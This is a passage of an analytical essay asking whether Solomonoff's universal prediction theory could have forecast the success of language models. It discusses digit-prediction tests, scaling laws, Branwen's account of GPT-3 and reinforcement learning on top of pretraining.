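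They also report tests of 26 versions of language models with 0.8 billion to 35 billion parameters. The models had to predict streams of digits generated by a known class of 177,591 programs. Their losses were compared with that of a simple code that estimates each digit's probability from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture that gives this code a tenth of its weight can never have a total log loss more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, above the code's. Every model exceeded that limit. After 24 digits, the best model's loss was 4.5 bits above the code's, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

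The limit of 3.32 bits depends on the choice of one tenth, and a universal predictor could reasonably give the code less. Over 256 digits, the three best models settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, as a mixture would if it gave the code between 1/128 and about 1/8,000 of its weight. Their results are therefore compatible with some kind of mixture. Other models kept falling further behind, which is stronger evidence against the idea that language models in general predict this way. The models also gave some probability to symbols other than digits, which worsened their results in the test but is sensible for a program that has learned from ordinary text.

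Language models can be called "lossy" compressors even though Chinchilla has been used for lossless compression, because a network's weights alone cannot reproduce all of its training text. In lossless compression, the arithmetic coder stores the information missing from the network's predictions.

The dispute has limited bearing on the forecast, because a text predictor can be very useful without being close to universal. Language models write programs and answer questions even if Zenil and colleagues are right, but the models' success would then be poor evidence for Solomonoff's theory. Someone who had relied on the theory to predict that success would have been right partly by luck.

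### Scaling laws and the growth of skill

The universal prior says nothing about how quickly a real network improves as developers enlarge it. OpenAI's researchers measured this. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues found that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as its size, data and computing power increase. Branwen uses this formula for the models in the GPT-3 family:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

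L is the loss per token, measured with natural logarithms. C is the total computation used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 1.73. Each tenfold increase in C cuts the loss by about a tenth, so a thousand times GPT-3's computation would bring it down to 1.24.

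Such a formula, called a scaling law, is an empirical regularity that no theorem by Solomonoff or Hutter implies. Their bounds concern how much data an ideal predictor needs, and don't include the size of a network or the computing power needed to train it. The exponent of 0.048 comes from fitting a curve to results. If it had been 0.005, a thousandfold increase in computing power would have cut the loss by only 3 per cent, and probably nobody would have paid for GPT-3. Wan and Mei interpret scaling laws as ever closer approximation of the universal prior, but this doesn't yield the exponent either.

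A forecaster in 2016 did not have these curves. The early paper on neural scaling that Branwen cites, by Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, appeared in 2017.

For the forecast to hold, a lower loss must also bring useful skills, which a scaling law doesn't guarantee. For example, the small transformers that Delétang and colleagues trained only on Wikipedia got better at compressing text as they grew, from 30.9 per cent of the original size with 200,000 weights to 17.0 per cent with 3.2 million. But they did not get better at compressing other kinds of data. The smallest model nearly doubled the size of image files, and the largest more than doubled it.

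The other result comes from a small experiment in which Zenil and colleagues hid 48 simple rules for producing binary digits, showed each program the first 16 digits, and asked for the next 64. Context tree weighting had a far lower log loss than a small transformer trained on the same 16 digits, 0.81 bits per digit compared with 6.89. Yet it got 53.8 per cent of the later digits right and the transformer got 54.4 per cent, both barely better than guessing. Sixteen digits is very little data, so the result is weak evidence about large models, but it shows that one program can have a much lower log loss than another without being better at extending a pattern.

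Branwen explains why the two go together in large models. At first, memorising is the most compact way for a network to reduce loss, because it can store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition. But there are 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers, and 81 million of two four-digit numbers. Once the text contains enough different sums, the general method takes less space than memorising them. This is the trade-off of a two-part code, in which a longer program reduces the total length only if there is enough data. The explanation is good and fits the theory well, but Branwen gave it after seeing GPT-3, and it doesn't predict how much text or how large a network the change requires.

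GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability OpenAI had not built in. GPT-2, the previous model, had shown little of it. Branwen knew of nobody who had quantitatively predicted when it would appear, or who could say what the next fall in loss would bring.

### Why the curves surprised people

Branwen attributes the surprise partly to hardware. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast that computers cheap enough for ordinary AI research would rival the human brain in the 2020s. Until then, he expected the most powerful machines to go to more prestigious work such as physics simulations. Researchers therefore spent decades judging neural networks by what very small ones could do. In Branwen's view, they imagined that the flaws of these small networks would never go away. He estimates that everyone who really believed in deep learning in 2010 would have fitted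 into a medium-sized conference room.

By 2020, cost explains less of why other labs had not built a model like GPT-3, which needed only about twice as much computing power as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. Branwen thinks that OpenAI's rivals had the money and the people but lacked the conviction. In his account, DeepMind expected to work out the brain's methods one at a time and scale up each after finding it, while OpenAI bet that simple networks would learn most of these methods if they were large enough.

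Branwen was surprised too. He had thought the gains from larger networks were starting to level off and that networks of more than about 100 billion weights might be hard to justify. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and its performance still followed the scaling curve. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he recalls that many readers first found the GPT-3 paper disappointing, because scores on standard tests had risen only moderately for a model over a hundred times larger. Half a year later, the paper had won a best paper award, and researchers were saying they had expected the result all along.

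Branwen writes as a convert and scorns the experts who doubted, so his account of their motives calls for some caution. His list of people who foresaw the rise of deep learning is more useful. It includes Schmidhuber and Legg, who knew the theory of ideal prediction very well, but also Moravec, whose forecast rested on the price of computing. Branwen says they shared a belief in neural networks.

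### From prediction to action

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence already allowed a predictor to count as an agent, and Mahoney had shown how to get answers from a predictor. So the idea that a predictor could act was available well before 2016. MIRI's own 2016 agenda discussed training systems to imitate people, but nobody yet had a text predictor good enough to try this with.

There were reasons to doubt that a program good at compression would also write well. Delétang and colleagues note that good compression does not guarantee good writing, because a program that writes one symbol after another builds on its own mistakes. When they had Chinchilla complete the right half of photographs, the results became less plausible the further it got.

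Branwen reports that people tried this with GPT-3 soon after OpenAI opened access in July 2020, showing that the model could operate a web browser. A later system called SayCan connected a language model to a robot. Asked to bring someone a can of Coke, it planned the steps and often fetched the can. Branwen concludes that a model trained on text by and about people learns to imitate agents, and that an accurate enough imitation of an agent is an agent. He thinks of GPT-3 as an agent that cares only about playing roles. Janus found this as unnatural as calling physics an agent that cares only about obeying its own laws. They disagree about how to describe the model, but both descriptions are consistent with the robot fetching the can.

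A predictor that imitates people also inherits their choices, and this is where reinforcement learning adds something. In one common form, developers reward good answers but penalise the network for moving away from its pretrained probabilities. If the training works perfectly, the result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and β sets how strong the penalty is. In the earlier case, 70 out of 100 experts choose plan A although plan B is better, so a pretrained model gives B a probability of 0.3. If the reward is 1 for B and 0 for A, and β is 0.5, B's probability relative to A's is multiplied by about 7.4, so B's new probability is 0.76. With a weaker penalty, a β of 0.2, it rises to 0.98. Reinforcement learning can't raise the probability of an answer that pretraining put at zero, however good the answer is.

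The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues are consistent with this, since networks that predicted human games better gained more from the same amount of reinforcement learning. Zenil and colleagues explain why the reward has to come from outside the network. If a model trains a successor only to predict the model's own output, the formula for log loss implies that the best successor is an exact copy. They tested this on their hidden rules, starting from eight known digits. After 14 rounds of adding its own predictions to its evidence, one program predicted 53.8 per cent of later digits correctly. Another, which received a true digit at a random position each round, reached 99.0 per cent. Both perfectly fitted the evidence they had accepted, so the fit did not indicate progress.

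This is a very simple demonstration, because the right digit helps more than a score. But it suggests why reinforcement learning suits games, proofs and computer programs, where rules, proof checkers and tests can check an answer independently of the network.

AIXI also combines prediction with reward, but the theory did not suggest the order in which developers came to use them. AIXI learns about its world while it is already acting for reward. Language model developers first train a network on text without any reward, and reinforcement learning then builds on what the network has learned.

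### Other machines that fit the same theory

Someone in 2014 could have used the same mathematics to forecast the success of automated program search. Solomonoff's formula is a sum over programs, so the most literal way to approximate it is to run every program up to some length and keep those that fit the data. Hutter's computable version of AIXI also searches through programs. Zenil and colleagues still think progress depends on systems that build and test explicit programs or equations, and they say leading AI developers have begun to build such methods into their systems.

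The experiment with hidden rules supports the case for search. A program that searched a list of 11,250 rules and gave shorter ones more weight predicted 65.4 per cent of the later digits, about 11 points more than the small transformer. But the right rule was on the program's list, while the transformer had only the 16 digits to work from. A version of the program that weighted every fitting rule equally did better, at 74.8 per cent. In this test the advantage came from having a good list, and Solomonoff's preference for short programs did not help.

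The theory fits reinforcement learning agents at least as well as text predictors, since AIXI is a reinforcement learning agent. Because it fits text predictors, program search and game-playing agents equally well, it gives no reason to expect any one of them to succeed first.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how little the theory could change the forecast. Suppose someone in 2014 thought it 60 per cent likely that perfect prediction of text requires broad competence. Assuming each time that the earlier premises held, they gave a 50 per cent chance that there was enough text, 20 per cent that a practical learning method would be available, 30 per cent that it would produce general skills, and 70 per cent that the predictor could be turned into something that acts. Multiplying these gives the forecast a probability of about 1.3 per cent. If Solomonoff's theory then raised their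 confidence in the first premise to 95 per cent, the forecast would rise to 2 per cent. The other four estimates depended on facts about networks, text and computers.

A defender of the theory can reply that it at least made prediction worth trying. An attempt with a 2 per cent chance of success can be sensible if it takes few resources and the possible gain is large. The theory offered a good answer to the objection that guessing the next word is a trivial task unconnected to intelligence. It also provided a convenient measure of progress, log loss. A laboratory could have trained a series of larger and larger text predictors, plotted their losses, and checked what else they had learned. The results would have been a much better guide than the theory to whether to continue.

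This reply seems right, and Sutskever's 2011 work on text was roughly this kind of bet. But the reply shows only that the theory gave someone in 2014 a reason to include text prediction among the approaches worth testing, which is much weaker than a forecast. To rank it above program search or game-playing agents, they would have needed evidence about how neural networks improve with size, most of which did not yet exist.
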